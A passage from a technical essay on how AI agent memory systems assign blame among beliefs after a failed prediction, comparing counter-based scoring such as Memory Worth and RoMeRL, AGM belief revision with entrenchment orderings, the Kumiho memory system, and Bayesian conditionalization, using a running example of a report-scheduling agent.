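This is the wrong way round, because the agent has far more evidence for T. In our simple case a prediction fails if any of its beliefs is false, so each success shows that T was true at the time. After 100 uses the agent has seen 80 successes, but the rule gives each one only a fifth as much weight as a failure.

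In the report example, confidence in T would fall even faster. If J, F and L are each true as often as the agent's confidence suggests, all three hold on 0.98 × 0.70 × 0.95 = 65% of days. On the other 35%, the prediction fails even though T is true. Confidence in T then falls by about 0.022 per report and reaches zero after about 41 reports.

A designer could try to prevent this by choosing u and d to match the failure rate. With 20% failures, a cut four times as large as the rise would keep T level. But the failure rate differs between beliefs and changes over time. If the supplier becomes less punctual, T starts to fall again.

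Counters and the MemRL formula limit the damage. With either one, the number for T approaches 0.80 and stays near it. That value is correct as the success rate of predictions that use T, but too low as a confidence in T itself.

### What the counters measure

Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, studies this kind of counter in detail. Simsek's score, Memory Worth, is close to the one in EvolveR. Each memory has two counters. When the agent retrieves the memory for a task, it adds a weight to the first counter if the task succeeds and to the second if it fails. Then

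Memory Worth = weighted successes / (weighted successes + weighted failures)

The weights of all the memories retrieved for one task add up to 1. In the simplest version they are equal, so with eight memories each gets 1/8. A memory the agent has never retrieved has a score of 0.5.

Keeping two counters lets the agent distinguish a memory with 80 successes in 100 uses from one with 8 in 10, although both score 0.80. Simsek proposes that an agent consider suppressing a memory only if its score is low and there is enough evidence. In the simulations, this meant a score below 0.40 after at least ten retrievals.

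Simsek proves that Memory Worth converges, with probability 1, to the chance that a task succeeds given that the agent retrieved the memory. This requires the agent to keep retrieving the memory with at least some minimum weight, and to succeed at a constant rate on the tasks where it does so. In the proof, the difference between the actual and expected numbers of successes behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. It grows more slowly than the number of retrievals, so its effect on Memory Worth shrinks to zero.

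The theorem also assumes that, given the agent's history, whether the agent retrieves the memory is independent of whether the task succeeds. Taken literally, this would exclude every memory that helps or harms, since retrieving such a memory changes the chance of success. But the proof doesn't seem to need this assumption if the weights are equal.

As Simsek stresses, the limit is a correlation and doesn't show that the memory contributed to the successes. How much this matters depends on how the agent retrieves its memories, which the simulations varied.

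The first simulation has 100 memories, each with a random true usefulness between 0 and 1. For each task the agent retrieves eight at random, and its chance of success is their average usefulness plus some noise. After 10,000 tasks, the rank correlation between Memory Worth and true usefulness was 0.89, averaged over 20 runs, up from 0.66 after 2,000 tasks. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings match perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated. Setting the weights by the memories' true usefulness, which no real agent could do, raised the final correlation by only 0.01.

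This is close to the best case for the method, and it still took about 800 retrievals per memory because seven other memories also affect each outcome. The agent succeeds about 44% of the time when it retrieves a completely useless memory and about 56% of the time when it retrieves a perfect one, so the scores of the best and worst memories end up only about 0.12 apart. The scores can be used to rank memories, but they are poor measures of how good each memory is. On average, only one to six of the 100 memories fell below the 0.40 threshold, depending on the weights.

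An agent that prefers high-scoring memories could lock in its early mistakes, because it would rarely retrieve low-scoring memories again. This did not happen in another simulation, where the correlation stayed at about 0.90. But the final scores are so close together that the preference may have been slight, so this was probably a mild test.

### Good memories on hard tasks

Memory Worth does much worse when some memories are used only on difficult tasks. In this simulation, 70 general memories have random usefulness, and 30 specialised memories, which the agent retrieves only for hard tasks, all have a usefulness of 0.85. The base success rate is 78% on easy tasks and 28% on hard ones. The rank correlation between score and usefulness falls to about −0.33, so an agent that deleted its lowest-scoring memories would tend to delete some of its most useful ones.

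The scheduling agent could easily make this mistake. Suppose it has an accurate note about month-end jobs. It reads the note only at the end of the month, when the server is busy and many reports are late anyway, so the note's failure count rises quickly.

Simsek's remedy is to compare memories only on tasks of the same kind. Counting only hard tasks raised the correlation from −0.33 to about 0.14, but keeping separate scores for easy and hard tasks and then averaging them did not help. Even 0.14 is far below 0.89, and the simulation had labelled the hard tasks in advance. A real agent would have to work out which tasks are comparable. Simsek suggests grouping similar requests or similar sequences of tool calls, but did not test either method.

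### Memories that always appear together

If an agent always retrieves two memories together, their counters contain the same evidence. Simsek tested this with a very useful memory, the anchor (0.90), and a nearly useless one, the hitchhiker (0.05). Both scores converged to about 0.49 when the agent never retrieved the anchor alone, and they were still nearly equal (0.496 and 0.490) when it did so in 10% of cases. They began to separate clearly only at about 30%.

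Simsek warns against treating 30% as a general threshold, and the arithmetic supports this. Each outcome depends on the average of eight memories, so the gap between the two scores should grow in proportion to the share of separate retrievals. At 30%, the gap would be only about 0.02. The same arithmetic implies that the anchor's score can't rise much above 0.55 however many tasks the agent does, so Simsek seems to have been wrong to expect it to reach 0.90 eventually.

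If the agent uses both the clock and the log in every prediction, this rule will lower T and L by the same amount however many reports are late. To lower one more than the other, the agent needs some predictions that use only the clock or only the log, such as one about a job whose completion it can watch directly without the log.

The problem also arose with real text. Simsek gave a simple agent 20 sentences, which it retrieved partly by similarity of meaning and partly by score. The test used no language model, and a task counted as a success if the retrieved sentences contained the right keywords. One sentence about Czechoslovakia was correct for the first 100 tasks and out of date afterwards. Its score fell from about 0.97 to 0.17 over 3,000 tasks, so the counters did identify a belief that was causing failures. But a note on how to reverse a list in Python and a general note on Python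 lists both ended at 0.77, although only the first helped with the reversal tasks, because the agent tended to retrieve them together for their similar meaning.

### Whether more varied retrieval helps

Simsek concludes that agents should deliberately vary which memories they retrieve together. Later experiments suggest this works only if the agent does it carefully.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, explain why more data alone isn't enough. They define a memory's contribution as the difference in average outcome between using it and leaving it out. Suppose the agent estimates this by the average outcome of the n tasks on which it used the memory. The expected squared error is then

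(b + a)² + σ²/n

where b is the average outcome without the memory, a is the bias that comes from the other memories and from the kind of task, and σ² is the variance of the outcomes. With more uses, the second term shrinks but the first stays the same. After 10,000 predictions, the scheduling agent would know very precisely that predictions using T succeed 80% of the time, and it would still be wrong to conclude that T is only 80% certain.

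They also tested the effect of broader retrieval. They filled 10% of an agent's memory with irrelevant entries and ran the agent for ten rounds of operating-system tasks. One version used the MemRL formula, and another added a bonus for memories the agent had rarely retrieved.

| Method | Tasks solved in round 10 | Average undeserved increases for irrelevant entries | Irrelevant entries left in memory |
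|---|---|---|---|
| MemRL | 79.2% | 3.7 | 1.02% |
| MemRL with bonus | 78.4% | 7.2 | 1.20% |
| RoMeRL | 82.0% | 2.4 | 0.15% |

With the bonus, the agent retrieved irrelevant entries more often, so they were more often present when a task succeeded for other reasons. The agent solved slightly fewer tasks, but undeserved credit almost doubled. Yang and colleagues' proposed system, RoMeRL, avoids some of this undeserved credit by keeping at most four memories per task, such as the most efficient success and the latest failure. It still gives every retrieved memory the same credit, and they acknowledge that it doesn't solve the underlying problem.

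These results don't contradict Simsek's, because the two methods vary retrieval differently. In Simsek's simulation, the agent used the anchor both with and without the hitchhiker, so it could compare the two cases. A bonus for neglected memories retrieves more of them but doesn't provide this comparison.

*Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) describes an agent with six places for memories in its prompt. The agent fills some of these with memories drawn at random with known frequency, then compares the average outcome with and without each memory. This method scored a memory that was needed for the answer above one that was not 66% of the time, compared with 54% for randomly removing memories from storage and 50% expected by chance.

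Removing memories from storage worked poorly because the agent's search often missed the memories it needed. It never retrieved 54% of them on one benchmark and 67% on another. Deleting a memory that the agent never reads changes nothing, so even a useful memory can appear useless. The same problem limits uniform decrement, because the agent never revises a belief it doesn't retrieve. An out-of-date note can therefore keep its original confidence for years.

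When Behnam and Wang tested random retrieval, they made sure that the pool of memories the agent drew from included the needed ones. They also tried three practical ways of choosing this pool, but all three missed nearly every needed memory. A memory's usefulness also varied a lot between questions. Estimating it separately for each question raised the score to 0.78, but these estimates didn't predict how useful a memory would be for later questions.

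This approach isn't possible for some beliefs. The scheduling agent can leave out a piece of advice and see what happens, but it can't predict when a job will finish without an estimate of how long the job takes.

### Asking a language model which beliefs to change

Several systems keep the fixed steps but let a language model choose which beliefs to change. In *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a model compares failed and successful attempts and votes on a list of general lessons. Each lesson starts with a count of 2, gains 1 when the model endorses or edits it, and loses 1 when the model votes against it. The agent deletes any lesson that reaches 0. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses two counters for each entry, but a model first marks which entries were helpful or harmful, so an entry's counters need not change just because it was in the prompt.

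*CoEvo-Mem* (2026) goes further and asks the model to divide the credit. The model scores each memory in the prompt from 0 to 1 for its part in the outcome, and the update multiplies the task's reward by this score. This works when the task succeeds. But if a failed task has a reward of zero, the product is zero whatever the score, so the method would not divide the blame for a failure among the memories.

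All of these methods can reduce erosion if the model correctly identifies the cause of a failure. Confidence in T would not fall if the model attributed the failure to the late file. But if the model repeatedly attributes failures to the wrong belief, the errors accumulate in the counters and look like evidence. The agent that learned the false lesson about the lamp had also relied on a model's explanation of why a task succeeded.

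### Fixed steps in Hindsight

The memory system Hindsight also changes confidence by fixed steps, but for a different reason. Latimer, Boschi and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight is 20/20*, separate an agent's opinions from the facts it has collected. Each opinion has a confidence from 0 to 1. When the agent stores a new fact, the system looks for opinions that mention the same people or things, or that are similar in meaning. A language model then decides how the fact bears on each opinion, and the system changes the confidence c by a fixed step α:

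| The model's judgement | New confidence |
|---|---|
| The fact supports the opinion | c + α, up to 1 |
| The fact weakens it | c − α, down to 0 |
| The fact contradicts it | c − 2α, down to 0 |
| The fact is neutral | c |

If a fact contradicts an opinion, the system may also rewrite the opinion. In one example, an agent believes with confidence 0.70 that Python is the best general-purpose language for data science. Facts about Python's popularity in machine learning raise this to 0.85. Later facts about the advantages of other languages lower it to 0.55, and the opinion becomes that Python is strong for data science but has trade-offs. These numbers would fit a step of 0.15 if one supporting fact raised the confidence by one step and one contradiction then lowered it by two.

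New facts trigger these changes, not failed predictions, so the system doesn't lower every belief behind a failure or lower a belief merely because the agent uses it often. But the late report would affect the agent's opinions only if the agent stored it as a fact. The system would then look for opinions on related subjects instead of the ones behind the prediction, so it might find L, which mentions the log, and miss T. This rule also changes only opinions, and Hindsight would probably store J, T, F and L as facts about the world.

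The step is also the same size whether the evidence is strong or weak, new or repeated. If five documents repeat the same claim and the agent stores each as a separate fact, confidence in the opinion can rise by 5α, as much as it would from five independent sources. Latimer and colleagues designed the small steps to keep opinions stable, and suggest that a more cautious agent could use a smaller α. Hindsight did well when they tested it on questions about long conversations, but those scores don't show whether its confidence levels match how often its opinions are right.

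## Giving up the least entrenched belief

An agent with an entrenchment ordering gives up only what it ranks lowest, so it can leave T unchanged when a file is late, unlike an agent that uses uniform decrement. The rule comes from the AGM theory of belief revision, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes in legal codes. A legislature faces a similar problem when it repeals a rule, because other rules may still imply it.

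### Expansion, contraction and revision

AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set K of sentences. Each sentence is either in K or not, so AGM doesn't represent degrees of confidence. K is closed under logical consequence, meaning that K = Cn(K), where Cn(K) is the set of all sentences that follow from K.

The agent can change K in three ways:

- Expansion, K + p, adds p and whatever then follows, and removes nothing. So K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
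- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and enough other beliefs that p no longer follows.
- Revision, K * p, adds p and removes enough old beliefs to stay consistent.

The Levi identity, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, builds revision out of the other two operations:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

When the agent sees no report in the log, it first removes its prediction P and then adds ¬P. Adding ¬P involves no choice, so the agent must choose among J, T, F and L when it removes P.

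AGM doesn't define a single correct contraction. Instead, it sets conditions, called postulates, that every contraction should meet.

| Postulate | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | The result includes everything that follows from it | K ÷ p = Cn(K ÷ p) |
| Success | p is gone, unless it is a logical truth | If p ∉ Cn(∅), then p ∉ K ÷ p |
| Inclusion | The agent gains no beliefs | K ÷ p ⊆ K |
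| Vacuity | If the agent didn't believe p, nothing changes | If p ∉ K, then K ÷ p = K |
| Extensionality | Removing logically equivalent sentences has the same result | If (p ↔ q) ∈ Cn(∅), then K ÷ p = K ÷ q |
| Recovery | Adding p back restores everything the agent lost | K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p |

Two supplementary postulates govern how an agent gives up a conjunction, "p and q". First, if the agent would keep a belief when giving up p, and would also keep it when giving up q, it should keep that belief when giving up "p and q". Second, if the agent loses p when giving up "p and q", it should keep nothing that it would have lost by giving up p directly.

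The postulates for revision are similar. Success now requires the agent to believe the new information p (p ∈ K * p), and Consistency requires the result to contain no contradiction unless p is itself a contradiction. Inclusion limits the agent to what follows from its old beliefs together with p (K * p ⊆ K + p). If p doesn't contradict K, Preservation requires the agent to keep everything it already believed (if ¬p ∉ K, then K ⊆ K * p).

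Success is controversial for revision, because an agent may have good reason to reject what it is told. In an example from Pollock and Gillies, someone sees pink elephants but knows that this is a hallucination. Some later theories let the agent reject new information, for instance when it conflicts with a protected core of beliefs, although this could also keep a false belief in the core from being corrected. The scheduling agent mostly avoids the problem if, as before, it adds only what it saw in the log to its beliefs.

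### Ranking the beliefs

The postulates don't determine which beliefs to give up. Gärdenfors and Makinson introduced the entrenchment ordering in 1988 to do that. Here p ≤ q means that p is at most as entrenched as q, and p < q means that p is less entrenched than q. The ordering must meet five conditions.

| Condition | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Transitivity | If p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r |
| Dominance | If p entails q, then p ≤ q |
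| Conjunctiveness | p ≤ (p ∧ q) or q ≤ (p ∧ q) |
| Minimality | If K is consistent, then p ∉ K exactly when p ≤ q for every q |
| Maximality | If q ≤ p for every q, then p is a logical truth |

Dominance holds because an agent can't give up q and keep p if p entails q. Conjunctiveness holds because an agent that gives up "p and q" has to give up at least one of the two. Together, these two conditions make a conjunction exactly as entrenched as its least entrenched part. Minimality puts everything the agent doesn't believe at the bottom of the ordering, and maximality allows only logical truths at the top.

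When the agent then removes p, it keeps any belief q for which p is less entrenched than "p or q".

q ∈ K ÷ p if and only if q ∈ K and either p < (p ∨ q) or p ∈ Cn(∅)

The last clause covers logical truths, which the agent can't remove. The rule compares p with "p or q" instead of with q because the agent keeps q exactly when it keeps "p or q". This is because q is logically equivalent to the conjunction of "p or q" and "if p then q", and Recovery guarantees that the agent keeps "if p then q". Otherwise, adding p back would not restore q.

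Comparing p directly with q gives a different operation, which Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied as severe withdrawal. With it, the agent loses every belief ranked no higher than p, even those unrelated to p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a scholar who believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. Under severe withdrawal, there is at least one of these beliefs that she can't give up without losing the other.

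### Ranking the beliefs behind the late report

Suppose the scheduling agent ranks its four beliefs F < T < L < J, from least to most entrenched. Let C be their conjunction. For now, the agent doesn't question that C implies the prediction, so it has to give up C.

C is as entrenched as its least entrenched part, F. Because C entails J, "C or J" is equivalent to J, so the rule keeps J if J is more entrenched than C, which it is. The rule keeps T and L for the same reason. "C or F" is likewise equivalent to F, but F is no more entrenched than C, so the rule gives up F.

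The agent then adds what it learned, that the four are not all true. Since it still believes J, T and L, it concludes that F is false. It has therefore gone beyond giving up F and now believes that the file was late, although nobody has checked when it arrived. If the agent had instead divided the blame by probability, F would still have a probability of about 0.27.

If F and T are tied as the least entrenched beliefs, the agent gives up both, even though one false belief would be enough to explain the failure. It keeps L and J, and concludes that F or T is false without deciding which. This seems reasonable when the agent has no grounds for choosing between them, and the agent knows to check F and T next. But until it has checked them, it can't use the clock for any other job.

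Whether the agent still believes "F or T" after a tie depends on how entrenched that statement is. If "F or T" ranks above both F and T, the agent keeps it and concludes that exactly one of the two is false. So the agent needs to rank statements built from the four beliefs as well as the beliefs themselves. Four beliefs have 16 combinations of true and false, which gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 statements that differ in meaning.

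In 1988 Adam Grove found a simpler way to describe the same rule. The agent ranks the 16 combinations of true and false by how close they are to what it currently believes. After the failure, it rules out the combination in which all four beliefs are true and accepts whatever is true in all of the closest remaining ones. With the order F, T, L, J, the closest is the one in which only F is false. Ranking the combinations is manageable for four beliefs but much less so for ten, which have 1,024.

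The agent also has a belief, R, that links the other four to the prediction: if J, T, F and L are all true, the log shows the report by 6:00. To remove P, the agent has to give up at least one of J, T, F, L and R, so R needs a rank too. Suppose P is only as entrenched as the lowest-ranked of these five. If R ranks above F, the agent gives up F as before. If R ranks below F, it gives up R and keeps the other four.

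An agent would be right to give up R on the day another job occupies the server until 4:30, because then all four beliefs are true and the report is still late. But an agent that ranks R lowest will give it up after any failure, including one caused by a late file. Without R, it can no longer predict when a report will be ready, which is the kind of loss Laudan warned about.

### Belief sets and belief bases

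No program can store a logically closed set, because it is infinite. If the agent believes F, its belief set also contains "F or G" for every sentence G. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson and others therefore studied belief bases. A belief base is a set of sentences, finite in practice, that the agent believes independently of its other beliefs. The agent's other beliefs follow from the base, and the agent drops them when the base no longer implies them.

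Two agents can have the same beliefs but different bases. Let S be the belief that a second job starts at 3:00. One agent stores F and S as separate entries. Another stores F and "S if and only if F". Both believe F, S and everything that follows from them. If both learn that F is false, the first still believes S, because someone may have told it the starting time independently, while the second now believes that S is false. AGM has to represent this difference through entrenchment when it uses belief sets, but with bases the difference comes from what each agent stores.

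Contradictions also do less damage in a belief base than in a belief set. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so there is only one inconsistent belief set, which contains every sentence. An agent with this set could not recover its earlier beliefs from it, because the set is the same whatever those beliefs were. If a belief base contains two conflicting notes about a supplier, its other entries stay as they were, and the agent can restore consistency by removing one of the notes. Agent memories with unnoticed contradictions are therefore much closer to belief bases.

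Hansson's kernel contraction is a procedure for removing a belief p from a base. A p-kernel is a minimal set of entries that implies p, so p no longer follows from the set if the agent removes any one entry. The agent finds every p-kernel and removes at least one entry from each. De Kleer's program records similar minimal sets of assumptions in its labels.

With the base {J, T, F, L, R}, the only P-kernel is the whole base, so the agent cuts one entry, such as F. Now suppose the base also contains W: "if the log is accurate, it shows the report by 6:00, because a backup server produces it too". W and L together imply P, so {W, L} is a second kernel. If W ranks lowest and F next lowest, cutting the least entrenched entry from each kernel removes F and W. But L is in both kernels, so cutting L alone would also be enough.

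Kernel contraction allows either choice, so giving up fewer beliefs and giving up less entrenched ones can lead to different results. Here the agent should probably give up F and W, because L is well supported and the agent uses it for every job.

### The dispute over recovery

Recovery is the most disputed postulate, though it fits some cases well. If you stop believing that you have a dollar in your pocket and then find that you do, you seem to return to what you believed before.

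In other cases Recovery gives strange results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who believes that George is a mass murderer, and therefore a criminal. When they learn something that makes them give up the belief that he is a criminal, they also have to give up the belief that he is a mass murderer. Recovery requires them to keep the belief "if George is a criminal, he is a mass murderer", so that adding back the belief that he is a criminal would restore the belief that he is a mass murderer. Later they learn that George is a shoplifter. Shoplifters are criminals, so they have to conclude that he is a mass murderer.

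In another example, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. On learning that the book is a novel, they stop believing that she had any children. A reliable source then tells them that she did have a child. By recovery, they should again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, although the novel was their only source for this.

Recovery is hard to avoid as long as beliefs form a logically closed set. Core-retainment implies recovery for such sets, although it looks weaker because it requires only that every belief the agent loses contributed in some way to its believing p. Severe withdrawal avoids recovery but removes unrelated beliefs, and according to the encyclopedia, finding a plausible alternative is an open problem.

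With belief bases, recovery can fail harmlessly. Suppose a base contains "the coin was tossed" and "the coin landed heads". To give up the first belief, the agent must also give up the second, because the second implies the first. If the agent then adds back "the coin was tossed", the belief about heads doesn't return. Hansson replaced recovery with a postulate called relevance. Under relevance, an agent giving up a belief p may remove an entry q only if some part of the original base includes everything the agent kept, doesn't imply p, and would imply p if q were added.

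The critics of recovery seem to be right about agents that store text. Such an agent has no reason to store "if George is a criminal, he is a mass murderer" as a separate entry, so once it deletes its beliefs about George, the accusation should not come back. If the agent deleted an entry by mistake, it can restore it from a saved copy.

### Kumiho

The memory system Kumiho applies these ideas to AI agents. In *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*, Young Bin Park (2026) argues that the system satisfies the basic postulates for revising belief bases and does not satisfy recovery. (A different Park tested how language models handle retraction.) Young Bin Park has a commercial interest in these claims because Park's company, Kumiho Inc., offers the system's server as a cloud service.

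Kumiho never overwrites a memory. Each item has a series of numbered versions, and a movable tag marks the current one. When a user who liked warm colours says they now prefer cool ones, the agent writes a new version, links it to the old one, and moves the tag. Only tagged versions count as beliefs. To give up a belief, the agent removes the tag from every version that contains it, or marks the item so that ordinary searches skip it. A person can later move a tag back to an old version.

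Park gives an example in which recovery fails. A version contains three beliefs, A, B and C, and removing the tag to give up A also removes B and C. If the agent then adds A in a new version, B and C don't return. Park considers this correct, since adding a belief isn't the same as restoring an old state.

But the example conflicts with another of Park's claims, that Kumiho satisfies relevance. B and C may have nothing to do with A except that the agent stored them together. Park concedes in the proof that adding B back would not restore A, but argues that it is enough that the two shared a version. Relevance requires more than that. If the agent instead stores one belief per item, which Kumiho also allows, giving up A removes only A and relevance holds. But then adding A back restores everything, so recovery holds too. For a single stored belief, Kumiho doesn't seem able to both satisfy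 relevance and violate recovery.

Consistency is also a weak requirement in Park's formal model, because every stored entry is logically independent of the others, so no two can contradict each other. If one entry contains "the supplier delivers by 2:30" and another contains "the supplier delivers after 4:00", the model treats them as consistent, and the agent has to notice the conflict itself. Park acknowledges that the guarantees depend on how the agent turns its beliefs into entries, and that the deployed system doesn't do logical reasoning.

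Kumiho doesn't choose between J, T, F and L either. If the agent gives up P, Kumiho removes only the entries that explicitly contain P. It leaves J, T, F, L and R in place, although together they still imply P. Park describes this as deliberate, because checking what many entries jointly imply would take too much computation. Once the agent has chosen to give up F, Kumiho can follow stored links to find the conclusions that depended on F.

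Kumiho passed all 49 of Park's automated tests of the postulates. It also answered 93.3% of questions correctly on LoCoMo-Plus, a test of memory for long conversations, and scored in the mid-80s when the benchmark's developers tested Kumiho themselves. The best published baseline scored 45.7%. Kumiho did well at remembering, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether an agent blames the right belief for a failed prediction.

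### Where the ranking comes from

Gärdenfors proposed that an agent should give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value, so it should generally give up a single fact before a law of nature. When Uranus and Mercury strayed from their predicted orbits, an agent following this rule would have favoured keeping Newton's theory both times, which was the right choice for Uranus but the wrong one for Mercury.

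Park considers three ways a memory system could rank beliefs, but doesn't adopt any of them. The agent could put more trust in beliefs that are newer, that more conclusions depend on, or that have higher confidence. In the scheduling example, each ranking can lead the agent to give up a different belief. Suppose the agent recorded T a year ago and the others more recently, and uses J for one job, F for two, and L and T for all of them.

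| Basis for the ranking | Least entrenched belief |
|---|---|
| How recent the belief is | T |
| How many predictions rely on it | J |
| Confidence | F |

Ranking by use makes the agent give up J, the belief it has most reason to trust. How often an agent uses a belief shows how much trouble it would be to replace, not whether it is true. Recency is a good guide to a user's preferences but a poor one to most facts. Park suggests different standards for different kinds of belief, such as recency for preferences and the number of supporting sources for facts. That seems sensible, but the agent would still have to compare a preference with a fact when a prediction depended on both.

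Quine thought that people revise their beliefs in the way that disturbs the whole system least. A similar principle underlies AGM, but it doesn't settle which belief to give up here. The agent can give up F and keep J, T and L, or give up J and keep T, F and L. Neither change is logically smaller. To call one smaller, the agent would already need the ranking of beliefs by importance that it was trying to find.

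Confidence is probably the best of the three bases, since it is at least meant to reflect evidence. But entrenchment can't simply be probability, because conjunctiveness requires a conjunction to rank as high as one of its parts. The probability that F and T are both true is 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63, which is lower than the probability of either. An agent could instead rank single beliefs by confidence and give each conjunction the rank of its weakest part, which resembles Pollock's rule that an argument is only as strong as its weakest step. However, this method doesn't account for how doubts add up. A conjunction of 100 beliefs held at 0.95 would rank as high as any one of them, although the chance that all 100 are true is under 1% if they are independent.

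The most serious objection to the theory is that it assumes an entrenchment ordering, which is what the agent needs to find out. We concluded that F was to blame because we had put F at the bottom of the ordering. If we had put J there, we would have blamed J by the same steps. The postulates allow either answer. Huber (2013), in *Belief Revision I*, sets out the theorem that every ordering meeting the five conditions produces a revision that satisfies all eight postulates, and that every such revision comes from some ordering. So an agent can blame any of the four beliefs and be fully rational by AGM's standards.

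Almeida and Casals write that AGM gives limited guidance on how to get a ranking from users, data or expert knowledge. In *Toward a quantitative theory of belief change*, Doyle (2010) objects that theories of entrenchment don't explain why one belief becomes more entrenched than another, and so have "little or no predictive power". His model is meant to derive resistance to change from an agent's reasons, preferences and habits.

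For a single failed prediction, a defender could fairly reply that a Bayesian agent also starts with probabilities that Bayesian theory doesn't supply. Repeated failures are a problem for the original AGM theory, though, because it produces new beliefs without a new ranking. Bayesian revision avoids this by producing new probabilities for the agent to use next time.

Pollock and Gillies argue that even if an agent has a ranking of its beliefs by entrenchment, the ranking isn't enough, because new information can undermine the reason for a belief without contradicting anything the agent believes. They call such information an undercutting defeater. For example, an agent may believe that an object is red because it looks red. Learning that the light shining on it is red undermines that reason, but the object may still be red, since red objects also look red in red light.

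Suppose the scheduling agent believes J because 200 past runs in the log took under two hours. It then learns that all 200 used a much smaller input file. This doesn't contradict J, and the agent had no opinion about the size of those files. Preservation therefore requires it to keep J, but it should now doubt J. A supporter of AGM could answer that the agent had assumed the past runs were typical, and that the new information contradicts this assumption. But the agent would then have to store the assumption and link it to J, which is what a dependency record does.

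AGM is therefore more useful for checking a repair than for choosing one. Once the agent has other grounds for giving up F, AGM describes which other beliefs the agent must give up and which it should keep.

### How it differs from Bayesian revision

Bayesian agents have probabilities instead of plain beliefs, so comparing them with AGM agents requires a rule for turning probabilities into beliefs. *Two Approaches to Belief Revision* (Shear and Fitelson, 2018) uses the Lockean thesis, under which an agent believes a statement if and only if its probability is at least some threshold above one half. When the agent learns something, it updates its probabilities by conditionalization and then believes every statement whose probability reaches the threshold.

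The two methods differ most over Preservation. In Shear and Fitelson's example, an urn contains four black circles, three black squares, two red circles and one red square. An agent with a threshold of 0.85 believes "if the object drawn is red, it is a circle", because this is true of nine of the ten objects. The agent then learns that the object is red. Two of the three red objects are circles, so the belief's probability falls to 2/3 and the Bayesian agent drops it. An AGM agent has learned nothing that contradicts its beliefs, so it keeps the belief and concludes that the object is a circle.

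The same thing can happen with the late report. Suppose the scheduling agent's threshold for belief is 0.80. It believes J, T and L, and also that all three are true together (probability 0.84). It has no belief about F, which has a probability of 0.70. It then learns that the four are not all true. This is compatible with its beliefs, so under AGM it keeps J, T and L and concludes that F is false. Under the Bayesian method, the probability of T falls to 0.76, so the agent stops believing T. It also doesn't conclude that F is false, which has a probability of only 0.73.

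Shear and Fitelson prove that an agent whose beliefs are consistent and logically closed can violate Preservation only if its threshold is above about 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio. Their proof starts with an agent that believes X, learns E, which is compatible with its beliefs, and then drops X. Let x be the probability that E and X are both true.

- The agent didn't already believe E. If it had, it would also have believed "E and X", and learning E could not have made it drop X. So the probability of E was below t.
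- After learning E, the probability of X is x divided by the probability of E. This is below t, so x < t².
- The agent didn't believe that E and X are not both true, since together with X that would rule out E. So 1 − x < t, which means x > 1 − t.

Both limits on x can hold only if 1 − t < t², which requires t to be above about 0.618.

The methods can agree on the late report if the threshold is lower. At a threshold of 0.58, the agent believes all four statements together, since their joint probability is 0.587. After the failure, the agent concludes under both methods that F is false and the rest are true, which has a probability of 0.61. But an agent with this threshold would accept many beliefs that are only slightly more likely to be true than false.

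When the two methods disagree about Preservation, the AGM agent always ends up with all of the Bayesian agent's beliefs and some more. Shear and Fitelson therefore call AGM the more risk-seeking method. They also connect the threshold to the harm done by errors. If an agent gains r from a true belief and loses w from a false one, believing a statement is worthwhile on average when its probability is at least w/(r + w). For an agent that loses four times as much from a false belief as it gains from a true one, this threshold is 0.80. A high threshold seems appropriate for edits to an agent's memory, since a wrong edit can cause harm for a long time. With a threshold of 0.80, the agent should not record that the file was late.

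Conditionalization and AGM revision still give the same beliefs when an agent believes only what it is certain of and learns something it had not ruled out. Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2022), in *Four Approaches to Supposition*, interpret their later results as supporting the common view that conditionalization is a probabilistic version of AGM revision.

### Whether language models follow the postulates

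An agent built on a language model might try to apply AGM by reasoning in words. In 2026, *AGM-Bench* tested seven models on 2,400 artificial reasoning problems based on the postulates. All the models usually accepted the new information and avoided contradicting it, as Success and Consistency require. But they often violated Inclusion and Preservation by changing more than the new information required or by giving up unrelated beliefs.

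These failures are still errors if the Bayesian criticism of Preservation is right, because the benchmark uses the postulate to test whether unrelated beliefs stay the same. Under both theories, a late report is no reason to change a belief about an unrelated customer. When the models had to revise repeatedly, they also kept information that had been withdrawn. Models with reasoning training, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better on single revisions but declined faster over repeated ones. Both are old by late-2026 standards, so current models may do better.

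An earlier test suggests that it is hard to fix one of these errors without causing the other. In *Belief Revision*, Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) gave about 30 models extra information that sometimes required them to withdraw a conclusion. Most revised poorly, and those that were good at withdrawing conclusions often did worse when they should have kept them. Prompting a scheduling agent to update its beliefs more readily could therefore make it more likely to drop J, T and L along with F. A separate program can prevent this by letting the model edit only the entries that the prediction relied on.

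## Dividing the blame by probability

With an entrenchment ordering, the agent knows that it would rather give up F than T, but not how much more likely F is to be false. A Bayesian agent starts with probabilities for F and T and uses them to work out how far its confidence in each should fall.

The conditional probability P(x | y) is the probability that x is true if y is. When a Bayesian agent learns y, it replaces its old probability for x, the prior, with P(x | y), the posterior. This step is called conditionalization, and Bayes' theorem is the usual way to calculate the posterior. From here on, the confidences in J, T, F and L are probabilities.

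### Strevens's formula

The philosopher Michael Strevens gave a formula for failed predictions in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001). Let h be the belief in question, and let a be the statement that all the other beliefs behind the prediction are true. The prediction fails unless h and a are both true. The formula then takes three steps:

- By definition, P(h | failure) = P(h and failure) / P(failure).
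- If h is true, the prediction fails only if a is false. So P(h and failure) = P(h)(1 − P(a | h)).
- The prediction succeeds only if h and a are both true, so P(failure) = 1 − P(a | h)P(h).

Together these give

P(h | failure) = P(h)(1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h)P(h))

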